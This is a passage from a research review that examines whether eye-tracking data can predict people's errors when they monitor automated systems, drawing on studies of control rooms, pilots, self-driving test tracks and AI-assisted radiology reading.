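| 50% | 50% | 25.6 points | 0.84 |
| 66% | 66% | 9.6 points | 0.80 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.6 points | 0.68 |
| 85% | 85% | −9.4 points | unknown |

The AUC values are based on the assumptions that the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for detected and overlooked failures, and that Bruder and Hasse chose the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy. A detection rate of 34% gives the same baseline as 66%, because always predicting the more common outcome is right 66% of the time in both cases. In the last row, always predicting "detected" would be more accurate than the gaze model, although the model might still rank cases better than chance.

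So the figure is impressive if people detected about half of the failures, but means little if they detected three-quarters. The upper rows are somewhat more likely because the experimenters presumably wanted a task that was neither trivial nor impossible, but that's a guess about their design.

The phrase "75.6% of detections" could also mean that the model correctly identified 75.6% of the failures that people detected. In that case, the figure leaves out how the model did on the failures people missed, which are the ones that matter here. A model that ignored gaze and randomly predicted "detected" for 75.6% of all cases would do equally well by this measure.

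A model usually performs better on the data it was built on than on new data, because it partly fits chance patterns. Suppose a researcher takes four gaze measures in three time windows, giving 12 predictors, none of them related to detection. With 100 cases, half of them detections, a standard linear classifier would still get about 64% of those cases right. With 400 cases, it would get about 57% right. A fair test uses new cases. Because each of Bruder and Hasse's participants saw several failures, those cases should also come from new people. Otherwise the model could score well by fitting the gaze habits of particular people who detect many failures. Bruder and Hasse do not mention in their abstract whether they tested their model this way.

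### Looking more because something is wrong

People may have looked more during the failure because they had already detected it, a problem that also arises in the AutoCAMS click experiments. Someone who sees two aircraft drifting too close will keep looking at them, so a model that uses gaze from this period is partly "predicting" a detection that has already happened.

Gaze recorded before the failure avoids this problem, because nobody can react to a failure that hasn't started. The extra looking shortly before the failure is therefore the most informative part of Bruder and Hasse's results, and it fits Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional account.

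Knowledge of the system could also explain this link. If failures happen during operations that people can foresee, those who understand the system will look at the right place just before each operation. They would also detect more failures, because they know what should happen next. Telling everyone else to look around more often would then not help much, because they wouldn't know where to look or what a failure looks like. Hasse and colleagues similarly noted that other abilities might influence both monitoring and manual control in their own study.

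Comparing where each person looks before the failures they overlook and before those they detect could partly separate these explanations. If a person looks at the relevant area less before the failures they overlook, lapses of attention are a plausible cause, and a live warning might help. If each person looks about equally before both, and people who detect many failures look more overall, the difference lies in ability or habit. Bruder and Hasse discuss their findings in connection with selecting and training staff. Selection would require a difference in ability or habit, but their main result doesn't distinguish this from lapses of attention.

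### One miss and one false alarm in 40 minutes

Bruder and Hasse's participants faced repeated automation failures. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) came much closer to a first-failure design. Its 73 participants monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made only two errors, one miss (a target it failed to flag) and one false alarm.

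In total, 34% of participants noticed the miss and 67% noticed the false alarm, a medium-to-large difference (Cohen's h ≈ 0.67). Overlooking the miss is an omission error, while accepting the false alarm is closer to a commission error. Participants probably noticed the false alarm more often because it gave them something to check, whereas the miss gave them no reason to look at that feed rather than another. The order of the two failures could also have contributed, unless the experimenters varied it, because people become warier after noticing one failure.

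Participants who detected the failures looked longer at the centre feed and moved their gaze to it more often, which makes most sense if the failures appeared there. Participants who noticed the false alarm had a more complex scan pattern than those who didn't, which usually means the order in which they looked at different areas was harder to predict.

Foroughi and colleagues' abstract contains no effect sizes, but the sample size gives a rough lower limit for the observed difference. About 25 people noticed the miss and 48 overlooked it. If the researchers compared the two groups' averages in the usual way, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.5 (an AUC of about 0.64) to be statistically significant. The true difference could be smaller, since a study of this size only yields a significant result when the observed difference is fairly large.

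A gaze measure with a d of 0.5 would barely help predict who will overlook the unflagged event. Predicting that everyone will overlook it is right 66% of the time. Using the measure would raise this to about 67% at best, and even a d of 1 would raise it only to about 73%. Either measure might still be useful for ranking people by risk.

Another weakness is that Foroughi and colleagues compared scan patterns over the two minutes centred on the failure, so half of the period came after it. People who noticed the false alarm may have looked around more to find out what had gone wrong, or whether the other feeds had failed too. Comparing only the minute before the failure would give better evidence on whether gaze can predict the error.

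After the failures, trust fell among people who noticed one but rose among those who didn't, which could make later errors more likely. Parasuraman and Manzey's account would predict this, since someone who overlooks a failure thinks the aid has worked again. Because noticing a failure may itself lower trust, a low rating given after the session can't show that distrustful people were more likely to notice the failure.

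### Do people look more at an aid that misses things?

If looking at the right place prevents omission errors, people would benefit from looking most where the aid is most likely to fail. An earlier experiment suggests that they don't do this by default. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 participants monitored three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. The least reliable display failed about six times as often as the most reliable one, but participants looked at all three about equally and detected failures about equally well on each.

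Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, in which people judge the system as a whole rather than each display separately. This is plausible, but people would show the same gaze pattern if they knew which display was worst and still checked the displays in a regular round, perhaps because it was easier. Participants also detected fewer failures when their workload was high, which fits the idea that other tasks take attention away from monitoring.

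Participants failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, similar to the twofold gap in the near-perfect study. The equal share of gaze on each display can't explain this gap, because both kinds of failure came from the same automated displays. A likelier reason is again that a false alarm directs people to the place to check, while a miss doesn't. The reported gaze result is an average over all participants, so it doesn't show whether those who looked more at a display caught more of its misses.

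People change where they look when an aid has an obvious tendency to miss things. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had four groups fly simulated drones while completing a mission, searching the ground and watching for system failures. One group had no automated aid, one had an aid that was always right, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. One of these two aids erred mostly by giving false alerts, and the other mostly by missing failures.

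Participants whose aid missed failures looked less at the ground, apparently because they were checking the system themselves. Those whose aid gave false alerts were slower to look at the system after an alert. Wickens and colleagues relate this to Joachim Meyer's model, in which false alerts reduce compliance (how people respond to an alert) and misses reduce reliance (what people do while the aid is silent). Reliance has a narrower meaning here than in recent work on AI.

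Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found a similar pattern in their click log. Missed alarms in training led people to check more during quiet periods, but not to check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Together, the gaze and click results suggest that experience with one type of failure mainly changes the behaviour that would catch that type.

These results conflict less with the 2019 experiment than they seem to. Participants in that experiment would have had to learn which of three displays failed most, while those in the drone experiment only had to notice that their one aid missed a lot. The drone experiment compared groups with different aids, so it shows that an aid's errors can change where people look, but not that people within a group who looked less at the system missed more failures.

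It also shows that extra checking of the system takes time away from searching the ground, where people can miss things too. These participants would score well on a gaze measure that counts only looks at the system, but poorly on one that counts looks at the ground. Which score is right depends on how serious each kind of miss is.

### When gaze matters less

In *Eye movements and verbal communication as indicators*, Bruder, Barzantny and Schulze Kissing (2018) recorded the gaze and conversation of 21 teams of three as they monitored a simulated control room. People who detected system failures in time communicated significantly differently from those who didn't, but their eye movements differed only "to some extent". One likely reason is that a colleague can tell someone about a failure they haven't looked at. A gaze model built on people working alone would then predict an omission error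 for someone who already knows about the failure.

People can also miss a signal they look at. *Vigilant Air Traffic Control* reports more than a hundred cases in which people in a simulated control tower looked at a visual warning but did not see it.

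## Why do people look at the right data and still err?

Someone who looks at the right reading still has to understand what it shows and then act on it, even if that means overruling the aid. People make mistakes at both steps, but a record of whether they looked can only be used to identify those who didn't look.

### Three routes to the same error

An operator might close a valve because of a false leak alert even though the flow reading is normal. They may never have fixated on the reading. They may have fixated on it without taking it in, because their mind was elsewhere or they didn't work out what a normal flow implies. Or they may have understood that the reading contradicted the alert but discounted it, perhaps because they suspected a faulty sensor. The table shows the expected gaze in each case.

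| Route to the error | Expected gaze on the flow reading |
|---|---|
| Never fixated | None |
| Fixated but not taken in | At least one fixation, perhaps short, and perhaps no second look |
| Understood but discounted | About as much as from people who reject the alert, perhaps with several looks back and forth between reading and alert |

Only the first row describes a definite sign. The other two routes could leave identical gaze records, because a daydreaming operator can stare at a gauge for a long time, and one who firmly trusts the aid can dismiss a contradictory reading after a brief glance.

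Fingerprint examiners can make similar errors when they compare two prints. According to *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, cursory comparisons and comparisons of the wrong parts of the prints each produce a clear gaze pattern. But the researchers expected examiners who look in the right places and misinterpret what they see to have similar gaze patterns to examiners who decide correctly. Gaze data can therefore indicate a misinterpretation only by ruling out the other explanations.

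The click log from the AutoCAMS experiments doesn't show which of these routes led people to err after complete checks, so studies that recorded gaze are more informative here.

### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) recorded the gaze of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The aircraft's automatic flight system has many modes, and a short text label in the cockpit identifies the current one. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) appears to describe the same experiment. Ten captains and ten first officers flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles, dealt with several planted problems, such as mode labels that the researchers had changed, and then took a test of how well they understood the automation.

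In one of the planted problems, the aircraft was in a mode that would not start its descent at the planned point. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that four of the 20 pilots made sure in time that the right mode was on. Nine of the other 16 had fixated the label of the wrong mode but did nothing about it.

The remaining seven presumably never fixated the label. If so, a rule that predicts an error whenever a pilot doesn't fixate it would catch seven of the 16 errors (44%). Even if all four successful pilots had fixated the label, so that the rule gave no false warnings, its AUC would be only 0.72 and its accuracy 55%, compared with 80% accuracy for always predicting an error. With so few pilots, however, the share of errors that followed a fixation (56%) has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 33% to 77%.

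When their aircraft failed to descend, many pilots were surprised and didn't understand why. This suggests that at least some had read the label without knowing what it meant for the flight, rather than deliberately ignoring it. Better training might help them, but telling them to look at the label more often probably wouldn't. Failing to look was also a problem. Sarter and colleagues found that pilots monitored basic values such as speed and altitude far more than the mode labels.

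These were not strictly omission errors. The cockpit displayed the wrong mode, though without an alert, and every pilot flew with the automation, so there was no unaided comparison group.

### Hazards in plain view

People might overlook failures partly because the relevant gauge is at the edge of their view. Singh et al. (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, pointed out that earlier experiments had always put the automated task in the periphery, away from the tasks people did by hand. But comparing display positions gives only indirect evidence about gaze, because a gauge's position shows only where people could easily have looked.

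*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) provides more direct evidence of looking without acting. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead left the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to intervene to avoid hitting. Reminders during the drive kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%, 95% confidence interval about 19% to 39%) crashed with their eyes on the object. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a presentation from Volvo Cars, also reports that 21 drivers crashed and 55 did not.

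Checking whether these 21 drivers looked at the object would not have predicted any of their crashes. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to wrong expectations, saying the drivers did not understand that they needed to act. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this. It is plausible that the drivers understood the scene but discounted the danger because they expected the car to brake. However, a driver who stared ahead without registering the object would have left much the same gaze record. Some drivers may also have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous on a test track, in which case the crash rate would be lower on a real road.

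In the driving-simulator experiment reported in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, automation also seems to have delayed drivers' responses to hazards more than their first look at them. Drivers responded later, and with less time left before a collision, when they supervised the automation than when they drove themselves. Automation had a significant effect on the time to first fixation for only one event, and the researchers suspect that this result was due to chance. Part of the delay in responding may have come from drivers having to put their hands back on the wheel.

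Gaze earlier in the drive may still help predict crashes. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the complete drives of 54 of the test-track participants. Three patterns before the hazard appeared were associated with crashing: looking little at the path ahead, taking a long time to look up after a reminder, and keeping gaze concentrated on the centre of the road, which an observer could easily mistake for good supervision.

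### Fixation without awareness, and awareness without fixation

Mumaw and Billman use the pilot results to argue against relying on eye tracking alone to assess awareness. Pilots' minds wander, partly because sustained monitoring is tiring, and their eyes may stay on an instrument while they think about a holiday. They may also look at a display while trying to make sense of a complicated radio message. Or they may see what they expect to see, as when a crew checks the flaps before take-off and doesn't notice that they aren't set. Mumaw and Billman cite the crash of Spanair flight 5022 as an example, but they don't cite gaze recordings from the accident, so it doesn't prove that anyone fixated the flap setting.

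They also argue that pilots can pick up some information from the corner of the eye, especially movement, such as how fast the altitude display is changing or what the other pilot is doing. Pilots often then turn to look at it, but the eye tracker records only the look, not what prompted it. A system that warned pilots whenever they hadn't fixated a gauge would sometimes warn them about something they already knew. This matters less for a printed number or a mode label, which people generally have to fixate to read.

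Mumaw and Billman suggest combining gaze with other measures. An evaluator can ask pilots to say what they notice, hide the display for a moment and ask for the current airspeed, or test whether they know what a mode does. They regard the right control action as perhaps the best evidence of awareness, because a pilot who takes it has probably noticed and understood the problem. Relying on that action makes sense for training but doesn't help with prediction, because its absence is the error to be predicted. Asking questions during the task can also change what pilots do, since a question about airspeed reminds them to check it.

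### How people miss what they fixate

Look-but-fail-to-see errors are common even without automation. In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) note that people searching for a letter T among Ls typically miss it on 5% to 10% of trials where it is present. They argue that such errors are by-products of processes that normally serve people well.

One reason is that a fixation typically lasts only 200 to 250 milliseconds. Even at 40 to 50 items per second, about the highest rate anyone proposes, a person can identify only 8 to 12 items in that time. In one example display, about 17 items are close enough to the point of fixation to be identifiable, so the person will miss some of them even though their eyes are in the right place.

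People can also attend to an item and still miss it. In Wolfe and colleagues' model, evidence about what an item is builds up over time, and if it doesn't reach a threshold soon enough, the person moves on. They cite experiments in which people looked for particular objects, such as a certain shoe, and for anything in a category, such as any fruit. When the particular objects were much more common, people missed the category targets seven times as often. Categories take longer to recognise, and people had learned from the common targets to move on quickly. There was no reason to think they had attended to the category targets less.

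Rare targets create a similar problem, because people demand more evidence before reporting them and give up searching sooner. This is probably the most important explanation for errors with automated aids. If an aid is almost always right, a reading that contradicts it is a rare target, so a person may fixate the reading and move on before noticing the contradiction.

Expectations also steer attention within the area a person is looking at. In one experiment, radiologists searching lung scans for small white nodules missed a large black gorilla researchers had inserted, although they almost always fixated on or near it.

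Most of this evidence comes from searches through crowded images. An operator who reads one number on a gauge doesn't have to pick it out from 17 others, so the limit on items per fixation explains little in that case. Wolfe and colleagues also mention a rival explanation for some road accidents, that drivers saw the other vehicle and then forgot it.

In a reply, *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) distinguish six ways people might fail to see something and discuss how experiments could tell them apart. Even establishing that someone saw nothing is hard. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that people who said they had noticed nothing unusual could still identify features of the unexpected object, such as its colour or location, better than chance. They also tended to say "no" when unsure.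 So researchers who ask operators whether they noticed anything wrong may conclude that the operators did not see some readings they had partly registered.

### Can a model recognise a failure to see?

Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, tried to use gaze to tell such failures apart. Their 26 participants, all postgraduate students, watched a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic and counted aircraft as they entered, took off and landed. Meanwhile, 189 warnings appeared one at a time for 10 seconds each, and participants had to record the type of each warning. Li and colleagues sorted the responses into four categories.

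| Detection type | Fixated the warning? | Recorded it? | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blindness | No | No | 328 |
| Look-but-fail-to-see error | Yes | No | 109 |
| Misinterpretation | Yes | Incorrectly | 95 |
| Correct detection | Yes | Correctly | About 4,380 |

The last number is correct only if all 4,914 warnings were included in the count. In total, 204 of the 532 failures (38%) came after a fixation on the warning.

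Li and colleagues trained seven kinds of machine-learning model to recognise the four types, using roughly 100 cases of each. With gaze data alone, the best models were 74% accurate, compared with about 26% for always guessing the most common type. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 79% accuracy and 80% precision, meaning that about 80% of the cases it assigned to a type belonged there. But this model was also told whether the warning had come immediately after another one, so its results don't reflect gaze alone.

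Part of this success is circular, because Li and colleagues define ordinary blindness by the absence of fixations on the warning, and the number of those fixations is one of the model's inputs. Unsurprisingly, the best models recognised this type almost perfectly. If the random forest got all 108 of these cases right, its accuracy on the other three types was about 72%. The same calculation gives about 65% for the models that used only gaze. Both figures are well above the 35% expected from always choosing the most common of the three.

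Even the 65% may overstate how well gaze reveals what people saw. Li and colleagues analysed gaze from when a warning appeared until the participant recorded it, or for the full 10 seconds if they didn't. Recording a warning also meant using a separate part of the screen, which probably required a large eye movement. The average size of eye movements was the most important feature for recognising look-but-fail-to-see errors, so the model may partly have detected whether people responded. Some participants may also have seen a warning but run out of time to record it, since these errors were more frequent when one warning directly followed another.

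On the balanced sample, the random forest had a precision of 85% for look-but-fail-to-see errors and found 77% of them. In the full experiment, these errors occurred with only about 2% of all warnings. If the model made mistakes at the same rates on the full set, only about 20% to 27% of its look-but-fail-to-see labels would be correct.

The main limitation for omission errors is that the participants missed warnings, which are events that a system did flag. If an event weren't flagged, nothing would indicate which part of the display a model should analyse.

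### Fixation duration, pupils and microsaccades

Li and colleagues found no significant difference in total fixation time on the warning between look-but-fail-to-see errors and correct detections (adjusted p = 1.000). The number of fixations did not differ significantly either. A sample of 26 people could easily miss a small difference, but the result gives no reason to expect a useful one.

Fixation duration is also hard to interpret. Mumaw and Billman mention evidence that skilled pilots make shorter fixations because they extract information faster, so a short look can mean either expertise or inattention. Long looks don't guarantee detection either. In 58% of the errors in one chest X-ray study covered by *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, readers had apparently looked at the abnormality for some time and decided against reporting it.

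Pupils widen with mental effort, so researchers have also checked pupil size for signs of processing. In Li and colleagues' data, the size of the right pupil differed between look-but-fail-to-see errors and correct detections (p = .015), but the size of the left pupil did not differ significantly across the four types. Since both pupils normally widen together, an effect in only one eye may well be due to chance. Li and colleagues also interpret the difference inconsistently, first as a sign that correct detection is more demanding and later as a sign of higher workload during the errors.

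Microsaccades are tiny involuntary eye movements that people make while looking steadily at something. In *Microsaccades Distinguish Looking From Seeing*, Krueger, Schneider and colleagues (2019) asked 18 students to spot differences between two pictures, do mental arithmetic, or do both at once. Students made 0.53 microsaccades per second (assuming the usual unit) when they viewed simple shapes without a task, 0.92 when they searched easy pictures, and 1.09 when they searched hard ones. Counting in their heads reduced the rate from 0.96 to about 0.80, whether the counting was easy or hard.

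Krueger and colleagues conclude that the microsaccade rate reflects how much visual attention people give to a task. This is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't support the claim in the title, because it didn't compare microsaccades on differences that students spotted with those on differences they looked at but missed. The rate was highest in the hard pictures, where students found only about 26% of the differences, compared with 94% in the easy ones. A high rate may therefore indicate effort to see rather than success. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that fine detail in the hard pictures could also have raised the rate. Their statistics are also slightly puzzling, since the degrees of freedom imply 22 participants, not 18.

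Even if the effect is real, microsaccades are too infrequent to classify a single glance. At the rates above, an operator who looks at the flow reading for 0.8 seconds would average 0.77 microsaccades if concentrating on the display and 0.64 if doing sums in their head. If microsaccades occur at random at these rates, counting them gives an AUC of about 0.54. The equipment is another obstacle, because Krueger and colleagues used a tracker that took 1,000 measurements per second and a support that held each student's head still.

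## Does gaze separate right from wrong judgments when an aid marks medical images?

Gaze may separate right from wrong judgments slightly, but few studies have tested this. Experiments show fairly consistently that an aid's marks change where people look, but this doesn't mean that gaze can predict which images a person will get wrong. For example, if marks made everyone search 10% less of every image, gaze still couldn't distinguish the images people got wrong from those they got right.

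### Two errors in one image

An aid that marks suspicious spots on medical images can cause both kinds of error in one task. A reader, the person who interprets the images, commits a commission error by accepting a mark on healthy tissue, and an omission error by missing a tumour because the aid didn't mark it. One image can contain both a false mark and an unmarked tumour. Experimenters can score both errors because they know from biopsies or years of follow-up who had cancer. They can also have the same person read each image with and without the aid.

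Gaze is harder to interpret with marked medical images than in the AutoCAMS task, where the diagnosis and the readings were in different places. A mark lies on top of the source data, so an eye tracker can't distinguish looking at the mark from checking the tissue under it. Nearly all readers who judge a false mark will have fixated that tissue, whether they accept or reject the mark. Gaze is more promising as a predictor of omission errors, because a reader may never look at an unmarked lesion.

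Marks may also change how people judge something they have already found. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the aid gave an incorrect cue. The same laboratory found this effect in only some of its experiments.

### How researchers classify missed lesions

Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and colleagues used gaze to sort the lung nodules that readers missed on chest X-rays. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives their criteria and results.

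| Type of miss | Gaze within 2.8° of the nodule | Share of misses | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | No fixation | About 30% | The reader never looked there |
| Recognition error | Less than 600 milliseconds | About 25% | The reader looked but didn't pick out the nodule |
| Decision error | More than 600 milliseconds | About 45% | The reader noticed something and dismissed it |

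At a viewing distance of 60 cm, 2.8° is about 3 cm. A system that checked only whether readers had looked at each nodule would have caught about 30% of these misses.

The last column is inferred from dwell time. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* criticises using a single cut-off, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. A reader who looks at a faint nodule for 700 milliseconds may not have recognised it.

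The shares of search, recognition and decision errors also vary by task. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors were relatively rare when radiologists searched CT scans for lung cancer. In a virtual flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. A gaze rule that works for one type of scan may therefore fail for another.

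Long looks can also accompany missed findings. In the chest X-ray studies covered by *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, readers looked at 65% of missed nodules for more than a second. They took less than a second to make 50% to 80% of their correct decisions not to report a healthy area. Flagging every unreported area that a reader looked at for more than a second would catch 65% of the misses but also flag 20% to 50% of the healthy areas. That gives an AUC of about 0.58 to 0.73.

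This is evidence that gaze can help predict errors on individual lesions, but it comes from readers who had no aid. The rule would also produce many false alarms, because readers look at far more healthy spots than missed nodules. With one missed nodule and ten healthy spots, it would flag two to five of the healthy spots on average. An aid could make the rule even less accurate, because its false marks may lead readers to look longer at healthy tissue.

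### Do marks narrow the search?

In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe asked 47 people without medical training to search artificial images for a target. In both experiments, people with an aid searched less of the image than people without one. In the first, the marks showed where a target might be, and people missed unmarked targets more often than equivalent targets in images without any marks. In the second, the marks gave information about what an object was, and people did not miss significantly more unmarked targets.

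Both experiments support the claim that marks change gaze. But the search narrowed in both and omission errors increased in only one, so a narrower search probably isn't enough to cause these errors. Comparing average search areas also doesn't show whether the people who searched least missed the most unmarked targets.

Typically, half of the images in such experiments contain a target, whereas cancers are rare in screening. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, found that simple marks made people miss even more unmarked targets when targets were rare. An interactive aid, which generally shows its assessment of a spot only when the reader asks for it, did not have this effect. One explanation is that people do more of the searching themselves when they have to choose a spot before consulting the aid.

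A narrower search can also be a sign of skill. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that experts learn which parts of an image they can skip. In one study of CT scans, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that part contained 75% of the nodules.

The percentage of an image that a reader has "searched" also depends on how far from each fixation researchers assume the reader can see. One study of lung nodules put the most effective radius at 3.5°, while another found that detection fell by half at 5°. Comparing the same readers with and without marks partly avoids this problem, provided the marks don't change how much readers notice around each fixation.

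### Radiologists reading with and without AI

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a narrower search can be efficient. Twelve breast-screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, with and without a commercial AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. Half of the women had breast cancer.

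| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | < .001 |
| Cancers detected | 81.7% | 87.2% | .06 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% | .46 |
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | .004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | .006 |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | .33 |

The AUC here measures how well the radiologists ranked cancer cases above healthy ones, not how well gaze predicted their errors. With AI, their gaze covered about 14% less of the breast, they spent more time looking at the lesions, and they were more accurate overall. Someone who took the lower coverage as a sign of complacency would have wrongly expected accuracy to fall.

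These averages don't show whether gaze predicted errors on particular cases. Radiologists using AI missed the cancer in 115 of 900 readings of cancer cases, and a test of prediction would have to compare their gaze in those readings with their gaze in the other 785. The averages also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the benefit of correct marks could hide omission errors on the cancers the AI missed.

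Marks don't always narrow the search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspected nodules and at least two weeks later without them. With correct boxes, readers found the nodules 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at them for 1.3 seconds longer. Their gaze also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, and they took 4.9 seconds longer per image. Session order could explain part of this increase, because the readers always saw the boxes first, when the images and the task were new.

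Video scans of the colon offer further evidence that marks attract gaze. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a study in which 42 readers watched videos of 15 cases, each with a single growth called a polyp. Readers' eyes began to follow the polyp after a median of 0.48 seconds with marks and 0.58 seconds without. Readers identified 87% of polyps with marks and 74% without, although the article elsewhere gives the second figure as 47%. Steve Halligan, one of the researchers, warned that attention to marks might lead readers to miss unmarked polyps.

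### What happens when the AI is wrong?

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 10 readers from the British breast-screening programme, who interpreted 60 cases without AI and again with AI six weeks later. They deliberately included many AI errors; the AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in 14 others.

On the cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Readers also made slightly fewer fixations in these cases (0.44 per second compared with 0.47, p = 0.03), a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. People normally make three or four fixations per second, so the researchers probably counted only some of them.

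Others have treated this small change as important. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues as suggesting that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the eye-tracking data explained the mechanism. But the reported fixation rate covers the whole reading, so it doesn't show whether readers looked less at the cancer itself. To find out, Taib and colleagues would need to compare gaze on the cancers readers missed with gaze on those they found.

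The results for false marks are another reason to doubt that looking less caused the errors. In healthy cases that the AI marked, readers' average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. Readers looked slightly less, by one measure or another, at both kinds of case, but became less accurate on the missed cancers and more accurate on the healthy cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* instead reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, which contradicts the researchers' abstract.

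Readers may have become more accurate on these healthy cases because the false marks had low scores, which reassured them. The AI marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. In one healthy case that AuntMinnie shows, the marks had scores between 10 and 35. Six of 10 readers wrongly reported something suspicious in that case without AI, but only two did with it.

More definite advice can cause many commission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using a supposed AI system. When the system suggested the wrong diagnostic category, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures don't include gaze data, so they can't show whether radiologists who followed the wrong suggestion had inspected the image less.

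According to Hall, Taib and colleagues also report that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is some evidence against a general change between the two rounds, which always came in the same order. But it would be surprising if gaze really depended on whether the AI was right, since a reader can't tell from the absence of a mark whether a breast is healthy or the AI has missed something. The experiment could easily have missed a change in the healthy cases that the AI correctly left unmarked, since there were only six.

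The mammogram results of Taib and colleagues and those of Gommers and colleagues are compatible. Suppose an AI leaves 10% of cancers unmarked. If using it lowers readers' detection of those cancers by 32 percentage points and raises their detection of the other 90% by 10 points, their overall sensitivity rises by about 6 points, close to the increase that Gommers and colleagues found. An aid can therefore improve average accuracy and still cause serious omission errors.

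### One reader who looked less and erred more

Matsumoto and colleagues also included AI errors, but restricted their main gaze analysis to the 96 correctly marked nodules. Their tables hint at differences between readers, which they don't analyse in detail. The coverage figures below are medians for the correctly marked images. The other rows cover 12 images with a nodule but no box, and 12 healthy images with a false box. Each cell gives the result without boxes, then with them.

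| Measure | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung area covered | 68% → 86% | 47% → 53% | 62% → 74% |
| Correct on unmarked nodules | 7 → 8 of 12 | 8 → 2 of 12 | 5 → 7 of 12 |
| Correct on healthy images with a false box | 12 → 11 of 12 | 7 → 2 of 12 | 12 → 10 of 12 |

Radiologist 2 covered the least of the lungs and made by far the most errors of both kinds when the aid was wrong. But without boxes, the same radiologist detected the most nodules (79% overall, compared with 68% and 60% for the other two), but also raised more false alarms. Low coverage therefore did not in itself indicate poor detection. It may matter more when a reader relies on an aid to point out what they would otherwise notice.

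With only three people, however, the pattern could easily be due to chance. It also concerns who makes more errors, not which images they get wrong. Radiologist 2's coverage rose slightly when the boxes appeared, so an alarm triggered by a sudden narrowing of the search would not have gone off.

### Judging whether a machine has aligned two images

*Misjudging the Machine* (Cho, Taylor and Unberath, 2024) came closer to testing whether gaze predicts errors. In some operations, software aligns a 3D model of a patient's anatomy, made from an earlier CT scan, with X-rays taken during surgery. A bad alignment could mislead the surgeon. The software can't detect one because nobody knows the true position during the operation, so a person has to check.

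Cho and colleagues asked people with some background in medical imaging or image processing to judge simulated alignments on 12 X-rays. The display showed the model's outline over the X-ray alone, with circles around possible mismatches, or with arrows to features that might fit better. The researchers excluded 12 of the 22 people recruited, leaving 10, because the eye tracker failed too often, usually when participants had moved or wore glasses.

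The researchers divided each image into patches and gave more weight to fixations on patches where the X-ray and the model matched poorly. They then related four gaze measures to assessment error, meaning how far people's judgments of the alignment were from the truth.

| Gaze measure | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted fixation count | −0.219 | .016 |
| Weighted fixation duration | −0.220 | .022 |
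| Spread of gaze across patches | −0.074 | .216 |
| Unpredictability of moves between patches | 0.007 | .943 |

People who looked more at the mismatched patches tended to judge the alignment more accurately. Gaze and error both run from 0 to 1 in the researchers' plots, so a coefficient of −0.22 means the predicted error is 0.22 lower at the highest fixation count than at the lowest. This is a sizeable difference, but neither result has a p-value below .0125, the threshold under a conventional correction for testing four measures.

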